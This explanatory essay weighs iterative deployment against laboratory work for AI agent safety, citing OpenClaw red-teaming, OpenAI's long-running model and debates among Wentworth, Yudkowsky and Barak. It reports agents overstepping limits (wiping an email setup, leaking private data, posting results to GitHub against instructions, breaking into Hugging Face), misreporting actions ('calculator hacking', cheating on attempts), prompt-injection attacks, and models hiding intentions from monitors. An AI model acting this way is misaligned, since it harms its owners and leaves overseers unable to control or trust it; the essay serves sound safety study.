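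The number of accident reports may rise even as the rate per download falls. Downloads of the tools that Stein tracked rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, a factor of 175. If accident reports had risen fiftyfold over the same period, reports per download would have fallen by about 70%.

The counts are also unreliable. People notice a vanished database, but they may not notice for months that an agent filed an invoice in the wrong folder. A business that loses customers' data has reasons to keep quiet about it, and a single dramatic accident may produce dozens of posts. Companies that run agents on their own servers have logs that could show how many failures and opportunities for failure there were, but outsiders rarely see them.

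### Do the three demands add or multiply?

A large user base, adversaries and wide permissions each increase the expected harm, and the total depends heavily on whether their effects add or multiply. Suppose, for example, that a read-only assistant has a million users and no attackers. It fails ten times a day, and each failure costs £1.

| Change to the assistant | Harm per day |
|---|---|
| None | 10 failures × £1 = £10 |
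| Ten times as many users | 100 failures × £1 = £100 |
| Attackers who double the number of failures | 20 failures × £1 = £20 |
| Permissions that raise the cost of a failure to £100 | 10 failures × £100 = £1,000 |
| All three changes | 200 failures × £100 = £20,000 |

If the three increases were added together, the total would be £1,100 a day. The actual total is about 18 times that because the failures caused by the extra users and attackers also occur at the new, higher cost.

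The true interaction could be stronger still, because attackers have far more reason to target an assistant that can spend ten million people's money than a read-only one. It could also be weaker, because wider permissions make only some failures more harmful. A spelling mistake, for example, does no more harm when the assistant has access to a bank account.

To bring the harm back down to £10 a day by improving the model alone, the company would have to make it fail 2,000 times less often, or 200 times less often if people judge the harm per user. But because the factors multiply, taking away the permissions that made failures expensive would cut the harm from £20,000 to £200 a day with the same model, users and attackers.

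### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026, OpenClaw combined all three demands outside a laboratory. This open-source software connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, memory and tools. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues note in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that an OpenClaw agent installed on a personal computer can by default access all the files, credentials and services on it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over such an agent during ordinary browsing, without the user clicking on anything.

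Many OpenClaw agents also joined Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Shapira and colleagues report that it had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks. Far fewer people were involved. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered when it looked. Each agent that read the site took in text from strangers, so one hostile post could reach many agents with access to private computers.

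### Six agents in a laboratory

Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine. The agents had email, a chat service and unrestricted command-line access, and they could rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. The researcher then asked it to delete the email, but the agent had no tool for deleting a single message. After the researcher pressed it several times, it wiped its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the agent's email.

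Other agents refused an obvious request but granted the same request in another form. One refused to give an outsider the owner's Social Security number, then handed over the full text of an email that contained it. Another agent believed an outsider's claim of urgency and supplied a list of 124 emails, then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with that person.

One attack also spread between agents. An outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. In a large network, an attack like this might reach far more than one owner's computer.

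The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused repeated requests to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored messages. One agent noticed a researcher making a series of suspicious requests and warned a second agent, which then agreed to stop complying. Someone posing as the owner of two agents sent them a message claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rejected the message, but they checked it by asking that same account, so the check would have failed if the claim had been true.

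Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can occur, not to measure their rates. Their participants were trying to cause trouble, and the software was at an early stage. They also studied only six agents, which can't show what happens with a very large user base. Measuring how the demands interact would require running the same agents with and without attackers, and with and without wide permissions.

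Some individual failures nevertheless depended on a combination of factors. The agent wiped its email because an outsider kept pressing it and it had unrestricted use of the command line. If either factor had been missing, the email would probably have survived. The same is true of effects that multiply, where removing one factor removes the harm.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* also finds that ordinary software weaknesses become failures specific to agents when the model, its memory, its tools and its credentials interact. The study collects 543 suggestions from users for making OpenClaw safer, including limiting access, isolating the agent, monitoring it and requiring human approval. It concludes that no single fix would be enough.

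Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could prevent from those that may require a different design. With a tool for deleting single messages, the agent would have had no reason to wipe the email setup. Giving an agent a dependable sense of whom it serves is harder. The OpenClaw agents had a named owner, but they often did what the most recent or most insistent person wanted. This weakness matters more as an agent meets more strangers and gains more power to act for them, so it contributes to all three demands.

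### Keeping the demands apart

Businesses often avoid the combination. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 systems for which they had an answer, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% fewer than five. At 99% success per step, an agent gets through ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, and a person can correct its mistakes before it goes on.

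The interviewed teams also restricted what their agents could access or change. One agent that investigates faults writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Others make changes in an isolated copy, and those changes must pass automatic checks before going live. Another has only the access rights of the person using it. Just over half of the systems in the survey served the company's own staff, so mistakes were easier to spot and could do less damage.

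Widely used systems don't always have wide permissions. About a quarter of the systems had between tens of thousands and more than a million daily users, and some of these presumably stopped for human input within ten steps. Their developers deliberately gave up capability for control, which counts against the idea that commercial pressure always leads developers to favor capability.

The survey is limited evidence about agents in general. Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through professional networks, and do not offer the percentages as estimates for all agents. They finished collecting data in November 2025, before OpenClaw became popular. Most of the systems they studied belonged to organisations with engineers, customers to lose and rules to follow. Consumer products may be quite different. Muse, for example, negotiates with strangers on behalf of people who have no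 engineering team, and Bot Mutiny cites a figure of 3 million downloads for it by late September 2026.

Companies can also make a permission less dangerous without taking it away. After PocketOS lost its database, Railway changed its programming interface to delay deletions, as its website already did, so that customers have time to undo them. Agents will still sometimes delete the wrong things, but a customer who notices in time loses very little. The same delay would have protected Lemkin and Yue.

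### When people stop reading the prompts

Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, weakens many of these arrangements because they depend on a person paying attention. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of its steps and a person checks its work after every ten. If the person catches and corrects nine out of ten of the ten-step stretches that contain an error, a 100-step task succeeds about 91% of the time. If the person catches only half, the figure is about 61%, and with no checks it is 37%. The company could describe its product as supervised by a human whether the person catches nine in ten faulty stretches or only half.

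Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the users weren't necessarily careless. But a person who finds almost nothing to refuse has little reason to keep reading closely, and may approve the rare dangerous request out of habit.

Experienced users may stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. In an earlier analysis, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching is a reasonable way to supervise a long programming task, but the user needs enough time to step in. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds,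 and Yue failed to stop her agent even though she was watching it.

General-purpose tools make approval more tiring. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose, so software can easily require human approval for it. A browser can download either a file the user needs or malware. Asking for approval every time the browser is used will produce a flood of requests, but software that never asks will miss the dangerous uses.

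A standing permission like Robb's is a natural response to this problem. It spares the user dozens of questions about whether a keyboard is still available, but a permission that broad also removes the one question that mattered. Meta could have allowed routine replies and still required approval before Muse disclosed an address or agreed to a meeting. Robb would then have had perhaps one request for the whole sale, and would have been more likely to read it.

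Read-only access, narrow credentials and separate test databases work even when nobody is watching the agent. They suit agents whose tasks are predictable enough for a designer to decide in advance what access to grant. An undo window requires somebody to notice the mistake before the window closes, but not at the moment the agent acts. It suits deletions better than messages. A company could hold every outgoing email for an hour, but the delay would help only if the user read the emails during that hour, as they would with the drafter.

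## The case that deployment improves alignment faster than laboratory work

Replit separated its development and live databases only after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records, and Railway began to delay deletions only after PocketOS lost its data. People who favour iterative deployment see such repairs as the normal way a technology becomes safe. They argue that laboratories would have found some of these weaknesses slowly and others not at all.

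### What the reply assumes

The reply depends on AI progress being continuous, so that each system resembles the one before it. If next year's email assistant is a somewhat better version of this year's, it will probably misread the same kinds of message. A developer who has taught this year's assistant to ask before paying an unfamiliar invoice has therefore already done part of next year's work. If progress came in one leap, developers would learn little about the new assistant from the old one's faults.

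Defenders of deployment add that some failures appear only in use, because they depend on what real people ask for and do next. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained that all the data was gone.

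Sheahan, who works at OpenAI, found this case by having AI models search past conversations for points where a user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The search can find failures that nobody thought to test for, though it will presumably miss many that leave the user satisfied.

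Releasing an AI assistant in small steps is supposed to keep each failure small enough to recover from. Suppose each version gains one new power, such as paying bills, and each power brings three faults that testing misses. A company that releases every version deals with three faults at a time and has a good idea of what caused them. A company that releases only the tenth version faces 30 faults at once. Three faults can combine in three pairs, so ten separate releases produce 30 pairs in all, whereas 30 simultaneous faults can combine in 435. The advantage disappears if the company doesn't fix each set of faults before the next release, which is a real possibility when companies are racing each other.

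By the same reasoning, withholding models looks dangerous. A developer can keep improving its models in private while its rivals catch up. Capabilities then grow without being tested in the world and are released all at once, possibly by the least careful company. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt. A bank that has dealt with clumsy AI-written fraud can start asking customers for a second confirmation before more convincing fraud arrives.

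### From GPT-2 to a doctrine

Before OpenAI adopted this view, it limited access to GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. When it announced the model in February 2019, it withheld the full version because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the release of a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". MIT Technology Review reported that in May the company switched to a staged release, publishing successively larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full model.

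The smallest version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about 8% of the full model's 1,558 million. By August, OpenAI had published a version with 774 million. It planned to release the full model in a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change that plan. OpenAI released the full model in November.

By 2022 OpenAI was saying that it learned more from people using its models than from research alone. It had let outside developers build on its larger model, GPT-3, since June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It had capped the length of generated text because earlier propagandists wrote long articles. But it caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes,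 such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. A trial with longer texts suggested that the cap did little to prevent violations.

In this case, real-world use corrected a theory that had seemed reasonable beforehand. But most of these lessons were about people misusing the model rather than the model acting against its users' wishes, and GPT-3 could only write text. OpenAI had also started with a small group of customers and reviewed what they planned to build.

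In April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI said it would gradually release systems to more people, and that society must have time to adjust. It had worked on GPT-4's safety for more than six months before release and expected that later systems might need longer. Some testers of later models reported having only days with them, which fits poorly with that expectation.

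The fullest account of this case is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a single moment. If so, developers could only practise for it, by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power warranted. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

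OpenAI qualifies this claim by treating lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, especially when the training methods differ. It also says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might confine the model to a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users (as it has with some versions released in 2026), or publish only the model's outputs. Continuity between systems is a reason to think that lessons carry over from one to the next, but it doesn't determine how many people have to use a system before its developer learns them.

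### Barak and Bowman

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, shares the company's belief in continuity. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, he expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones. He concludes that researchers can develop safety methods on the models they already have, and that a method with no sign of working today will probably not work later.

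Barak is less hopeful than OpenAI has sounded about whether society can keep up. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But airlines and regulators needed 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, which means the risk halved about every seven and a half years. Barak thinks AI is changing far faster than aircraft did, and it has no single outcome to track, such as a safe landing. Institutions could therefore learn something from every release and still fall further behind. He wants developers to always devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety.

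He also considers detecting dangerous use more important than refusing it, partly because detection lets developers learn from deployment and may reveal new risks before they cause large-scale damage. A person who wants help with an attack can keep rephrasing a refused request and needs only one answer, but each attempt is another chance to be detected. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of detecting each harmful request, someone who makes 50 of them has about an 8% chance of escaping detection.

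Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, also relies on trial and error, but wants most of it to happen before release. His *Putting up Bumpers* compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would audit a model repeatedly during training, using several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found warning signs, they would look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary and try again. Monitoring after release would be a second line of defence.

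Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model cheated on programming tasks, and reduced the problem by adjusting the training before any customer used the model.

Bowman adds that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing before release. If he is right, many failures appear only in use because companies test too little, and better audits could find them earlier. But in his method, each round of auditing and retraining favours models that pass the audits, including any that have merely become good at evading them. Bowman thinks a handful of rounds could be too many if there are only two or three kinds of audit. He also expects the approach to become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people.

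### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the best-documented case of learning from use. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited number of its own people access to the model and monitored what it did.

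When earlier models met a restriction, they stopped and reported back. This model often kept trying, and sometimes worked around it. In one case it was told to post its results only in OpenAI's internal chat, but it published them on GitHub because the task's public instructions asked for that. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed such behaviour, so the company paused access.

It then built new evaluations from the incidents and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in use. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

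OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old system had, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks between that decision and the post.

This supports the claim that use reveals failures which a fixed set of tests will miss, but it fits less well with continuity. The model's persistence made it more useful and also produced the new failures. Millions of people could have used its predecessors for years without learning how such a persistent model behaves. The improvement from one model to the next may have been small overall, even though the increase in persistence was large.

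All the evidence comes from OpenAI, which gives no count of sessions or incidents and no failure rates from before and after the changes. The replay covered only failures the company already knew about, and the model may not have attempted the same thing the second time. The blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing and publishing the case, but objects that the new system mostly catches bad attempts without removing the model's tendency to make them. He accepts iterative deployment for finding an underlying cause but considers it dangerous for patching one incident after another. OpenAI also retrained the model, but its published results do not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the monitor.

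The case is also weak evidence for public release because it involved only limited internal use. The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark. A laboratory could have found that failure just by giving the model a long, realistic task and watching it closely.

Even this small trial affected outsiders. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The consequences were harmless, but OpenAI could not undo them. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during another evaluation, so whatever the company had learned had not secured every setting where it ran its models.

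### Testing new models on old conversations

Companies can also use records of past deployment to improve pre-release tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply and had a new model answer instead. An automated grader then counted failures, such as lying about using a tool. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions for 20 kinds of failure before looking at the rates after release.

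The method predicted large changes well. In 13 comparable cases, a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that earlier models had handled badly, did so in seven. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

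Williams and colleagues also found that replaying conversations would have exposed "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They established this in retrospect, and it is a single success, because they knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

Some predictions were far off. The predicted rate of calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 was 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over all 20 kinds of failure, the method did no better on average than assuming that each would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. OpenAI adds that the method can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, an assistant that handles 12 billion requests a week could fail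 60,000 times a week.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models may not recognise them as tests. Models often recognise ordinary tests and may behave better during them. When Williams and colleagues asked a model which exchanges were tests, it identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. It labelled only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

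Agents are harder to replay, since their tools act on outside systems that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with a programming agent. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool calls, a model acting as judge could hardly tell its responses from real ones.

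This work supports both sides. OpenAI could build such tests only because people had used its earlier models. But once it has the records, it can study them in the laboratory without exposing anyone to the new model. Even old public data help. Predictions based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old records are least useful when a product gains new abilities. Even a million conversations with the drafter won't show what people will ask the full agent to do, or what strangers will send it.

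### Ten failures mitigated in the laboratory

Whether deployment improves alignment faster than laboratory work depends partly on the speed of laboratory work, which may be rising quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), and had AI agents research ways to mitigate them. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes and used the resulting score to plan its next attempt.

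The score measures how much of the distance to perfect performance a method covers:

**share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)**

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

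The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with the 72% that Anthropic's full alignment training closed in the released model.

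Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea for each failure after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and was therefore partly luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

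The results are impressive for failures that researchers already know how to measure. But benchmarks and automated audits are only proxies for behaviour in use, and nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

A more basic limit is that the agents need a benchmark to work towards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may not have one, and that some may emerge only after an agent has worked for days. OpenAI's long-running model failed in much this way. Deployment doesn't solve the whole problem either, because people can't correct a failure they don't notice, as the researcher John Wentworth has objected. Barak also doubts that automated research will solve alignment before agents are in wide use, because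 he expects no clear interval between AI that can do expert research and AI that businesses everywhere depend on.

### What a fair comparison would measure

OpenAI's July case is mainly about finding unknown failures, while Chen and colleagues studied how quickly agents can reduce known ones. Their results therefore don't show which approach is faster overall. Even in the July case, OpenAI made the repair in the laboratory after pausing the deployment.

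Deployment also gives laboratory researchers some of the problems they work on. For example, the release of public chatbots let many people invent jailbreaks, which researchers could then use to build benchmarks. But in 2016, long before any company sold an AI agent of this kind, Amodei and colleagues had already described reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how people score it.

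A fair comparison would give two teams the same model, computing power and time. One team would see records of how people had used the model, and the other would have only laboratory tests. Outside judges would then try both improved models on new requests from real users, without knowing which team had produced which. They would weight failures by severity, look for kinds of failure that neither team had targeted, and repeat the check after further training. A company could run much of this experiment with records it already has. Neither OpenAI's studies nor the study by Chen and colleagues included such an experiment.

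The comparison would also have to count the harm done while the developer learns. Suppose an agent causes £1,000 of harm a day when it is released. By learning from use, its developer steadily reduces this to £200 a day over 60 days, whereas laboratory work alone would take 240 days to achieve the same reduction. Deployment is four times as fast, but users suffer £36,000 of harm in the first 60 days and another £36,000 by day 240. Whether early deployment is worthwhile depends on how much the agent benefited people during those eight months and whether money can repair the harm.

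A third team could work from the records of a few hundred employees. If it did nearly as well as the team with records from millions of customers, most of the £72,000 of harm would have been unnecessary.

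## What feedback from deployment misses or makes worse

An agent that does £1,000 of harm a day becomes safer through use only if its developer learns from that harm. Suppose the email assistant has started to file genuine tax demands as junk. Learning from a failure like this requires five things.

1. The failure has to be visible. Somebody must notice that a demand is missing.
2. Somebody has to attribute it to the model. A user who receives a penalty notice may blame the tax office.
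3. It has to be survivable, so that the people affected can try again.
4. The developer has to repair its cause. If the assistant distrusts all unfamiliar official letters, teaching it to recognise one tax office leaves most of the fault in place.
5. The lesson has to be relevant to the next system, which may handle mail quite differently.

If a failure doesn't meet all five of these conditions, it still does harm, but the developer learns little from it. If each condition held for 80% of failures, independently of the others, only about a third of failures (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%) would meet all five. The share would be somewhat higher if the conditions tended to fail together, as they probably do, since nobody can attribute a failure to the model if nobody sees it.

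### Problems that stay hidden

In 2022, John Wentworth argued that the usual cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again might fail for alignment. He thought people would probably survive the arrival of very powerful AI if the cycle works, so anyone who wants to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Researchers had already discussed two such cases, one where AI improves too suddenly for anyone to react and one where it deceives its developers. Wentworth added three simpler ways the cycle could fail.

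People may hide problems instead of solving them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail without a message, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but customers have as much trouble as before.

He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same effect. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Raters systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, so training favours those mistakes, even in a model too weak to deceive anyone on purpose. Suppose an assistant has 100 kinds of fault, and training removes 60, disguises 30 and leaves 10 as they were. The company sees a fall of 90% when the real fall is 60%, and it can no longer find the 30 disguised faults by asking raters.

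This could get worse as models become better at recognising tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. Some safety researchers expect observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero whether or not the models have improved. They also suspect that customers tolerate the misbehaviour they notice if the model is useful enough.

The second way the cycle can break, according to Wentworth, is that people may not know what to look for. In his example, someone asks a future model to design a fusion generator that anybody could build in a garage. The design works, and its owner publishes it. The owner never asks whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, so the model never mentions that they could.

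Asking an AI what to look for may not help. Wentworth compares the person in charge to a medieval lord whose enemy is mixing manure, coal and brimstone to make gunpowder. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right. He could test the powder only by mixing explosives at home, as instructed by an adviser he has no reason to trust. Hiring experts has a similar drawback, because people who know little about a field struggle to tell good practitioners from bad ones.

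Leaded petrol shows how hard it can be to trace harm to a product. It made engines run more smoothly, but over decades the lead made people more aggressive and less intelligent. A short laboratory test could not have revealed this, and a parent whose child did badly at school had no reason to suspect the fuel. An AI assistant that made its users slightly more gullible every month could do similar damage without anyone complaining. One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that the inventors of leaded petrol knew lead was harmful and sold it for profit, which would make the case partly one of bad incentives.

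Finally, trial and error improves only what people can measure, a point Wentworth takes from the researcher Paul Christiano. An assistant that advises Bob on whether to vote for Alice can learn by trial and error which advice pleases him, but not whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Engineers in other fields usually know what they are aiming for, but alignment includes working out what people want.

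### Does the cycle either work or fail?

One critic replied to Wentworth that he had set up a false choice between worlds where iterative design works and worlds where it fails. The critic argued that RLHF solves some problems and hides others. If the difficulty of alignment varies continuously, RLHF and methods like it could be enough for safety in some worlds but fall short in harder ones.

Wentworth answered that such methods make a difference in very few scenarios. Customers complain about faults they can see, and companies fix them for commercial reasons, so the easy problems get solved without alignment researchers. He thinks relying on the cycle will almost certainly fail for the hard problems. The critic thought more cases fall between these two. Methods might work only because researchers had studied them for years, or might fail early enough for researchers to develop better ones.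 The critic also found it odd that Wentworth relied so heavily on Christiano, who considers the effect much less serious than Wentworth does.

They disagree mainly about where researchers should spend their time. Wentworth expects companies to fix the problems that customers can see, which partly supports the case for deployment. The critic's continuous scale seems to fit today's agents better. Replit's separate database removed a real danger and hid nothing. Training an agent to give more reassuring reports of its work might remove some danger and hide some, and a company that measures only complaints can't tell how much of each it has done.

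Wentworth also considered why organisations that hide their problems have not already destroyed the world. He answered that wiping out the human species was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. Another reader suggested instead that badly run companies lose customers and bad governments lose support, so they usually collapse before they can do that much damage. But that protection also depends on people noticing that something is wrong.

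### Failures that nobody survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody would survive the most important failure to learn from it. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He accepts that they can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems beforehand, and he thinks that people with unlimited retries would work out how to align such a system within a hundred years.

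Weaker systems may provide incomplete information, because some problems appear only at higher levels of intelligence. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can mislead its developers by behaving well. Lacking better evidence, Yudkowsky supposes that this problem appears about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, so about half of them would first appear after AIs had begun to hide their intentions. Developers could try to create the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked when the real problems appeared.

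Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which distinguishes the time before AI could kill everyone from the time after. In material that accompanies the book, they ask readers to imagine choosing a colleague, Bob, as dictator of their country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because Bob would have a reason to behave well while the townspeople could still overpower him and refuse him the job. An AI that cannot yet take over likewise has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are.

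Boaz Barak replies, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, that capabilities have so far grown continuously, so developers will have more than one chance. If people fail, he thinks, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all". He expects accidents to grow in number and severity long before any AI could kill everyone, and he expects people to have stronger AI by then to help them defend themselves. His version of the story has many generations of Bobs, who start as interns, then manage teams, and perhaps later govern a town. Barak finds it implausible that every one of them would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in its other work.

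In the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, one participant argues that even if progress is gradual, lessons from systems that can't kill everyone still need to carry over to systems that can. Another, who disagrees with Yudkowsky, answers that the two situations may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A third suggests that AIs might learn to hide their intentions reliably long before they could take over. Researchers could then study only the AIs that were still bad at hiding their intentions, and these might differ in important ways from those that hide them well.

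The main question is whether a misaligned AI would show signs of its misalignment while people could still correct it. Present agents provide little evidence on this because society has been able to survive their failures, even when a victim could not undo the harm, as with the disclosure of Matt Robb's address. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore compatible with an email assistant improving through use, but it is a reason not to treat that improvement as proof that the same process will work for a system that could overpower its developers.

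### Patches and the next model

Barak concedes that people might see the warnings and explain them away. One of his critics thinks this is already happening, because developers respond to failures with "one-off patches" instead of fixing the underlying problem. Yudkowsky adds that a problem that a first patch suppressed may return at a higher level of intelligence.

Suppose an email assistant deletes a court summons because it guesses when it should ask. The developer trains it on thousands of summonses, and complaints about them stop. But the assistant still guesses, and the next month it pays a forged invoice. A developer who counts only complaints about summonses would wrongly conclude that the training had fixed the problem.

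This objection applies less to fixes that change an agent's permissions. Engineers understand why an agent can't delete a database it has no access to, so Replit could be confident that it had dealt with the cause. Nobody understands as well why a model guesses instead of asking. Learning from use may therefore improve the software around the model more reliably than the model itself.

Even a thorough fix may not help with the next model. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes OpenAI's view that progress is continuous. He expects "phase changes", after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the dangers, and he lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the models that may already have brought one. OpenAI's long-running model of July 2026, whose persistence the company's existing tests had missed, may be a later example.

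A skill can improve gradually and then jump. A network that is learning to multiply may memorise more and more individual products, then learn the general method and suddenly be able to multiply numbers that were not in its training data. A developer who had studied the network only while it was memorising would have been poorly prepared for the jump.

Mowshowitz nevertheless supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but considers it valuable only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He also disagrees with OpenAI about the history of GPT-2. He says the fears about that model look silly in hindsight, but at the time nobody knew what it would do, and the public was demanding that OpenAI release it openly straight away. A staged release let OpenAI test the fears while it could still switch the model off. For the same reason, he thinks a company can deploy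 a closed model more aggressively than an open one, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

He thinks iterative deployment is mainly a business strategy, and that it is "essentially a coincidence" that the safety case currently supports it. If he is right, OpenAI will still have an incentive to release models if the safety case weakens. He also points out that releasing ChatGPT mainly led to a surge of spending and interest in AI and far more money for OpenAI. Deployment can therefore intensify competition and make careful learning harder, whatever the company learns about its own model.

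A 2026 essay extends the doubt about future systems to every technical plan for aligning superintelligence. In ordinary science, it argues, theories have to survive measurement. Newton's law of gravity didn't quite predict the orbit of Mercury, and astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain the difference, but further observation favoured Einstein's theory. Nobody can test an alignment plan this way on a superintelligence that does not yet exist. According to the essay, researchers who study theory, the internal workings of models or the behaviour of weaker systems are all working on a substitute for the real problem, and will eventually have to rely on methods they couldn't test on a superintelligence.

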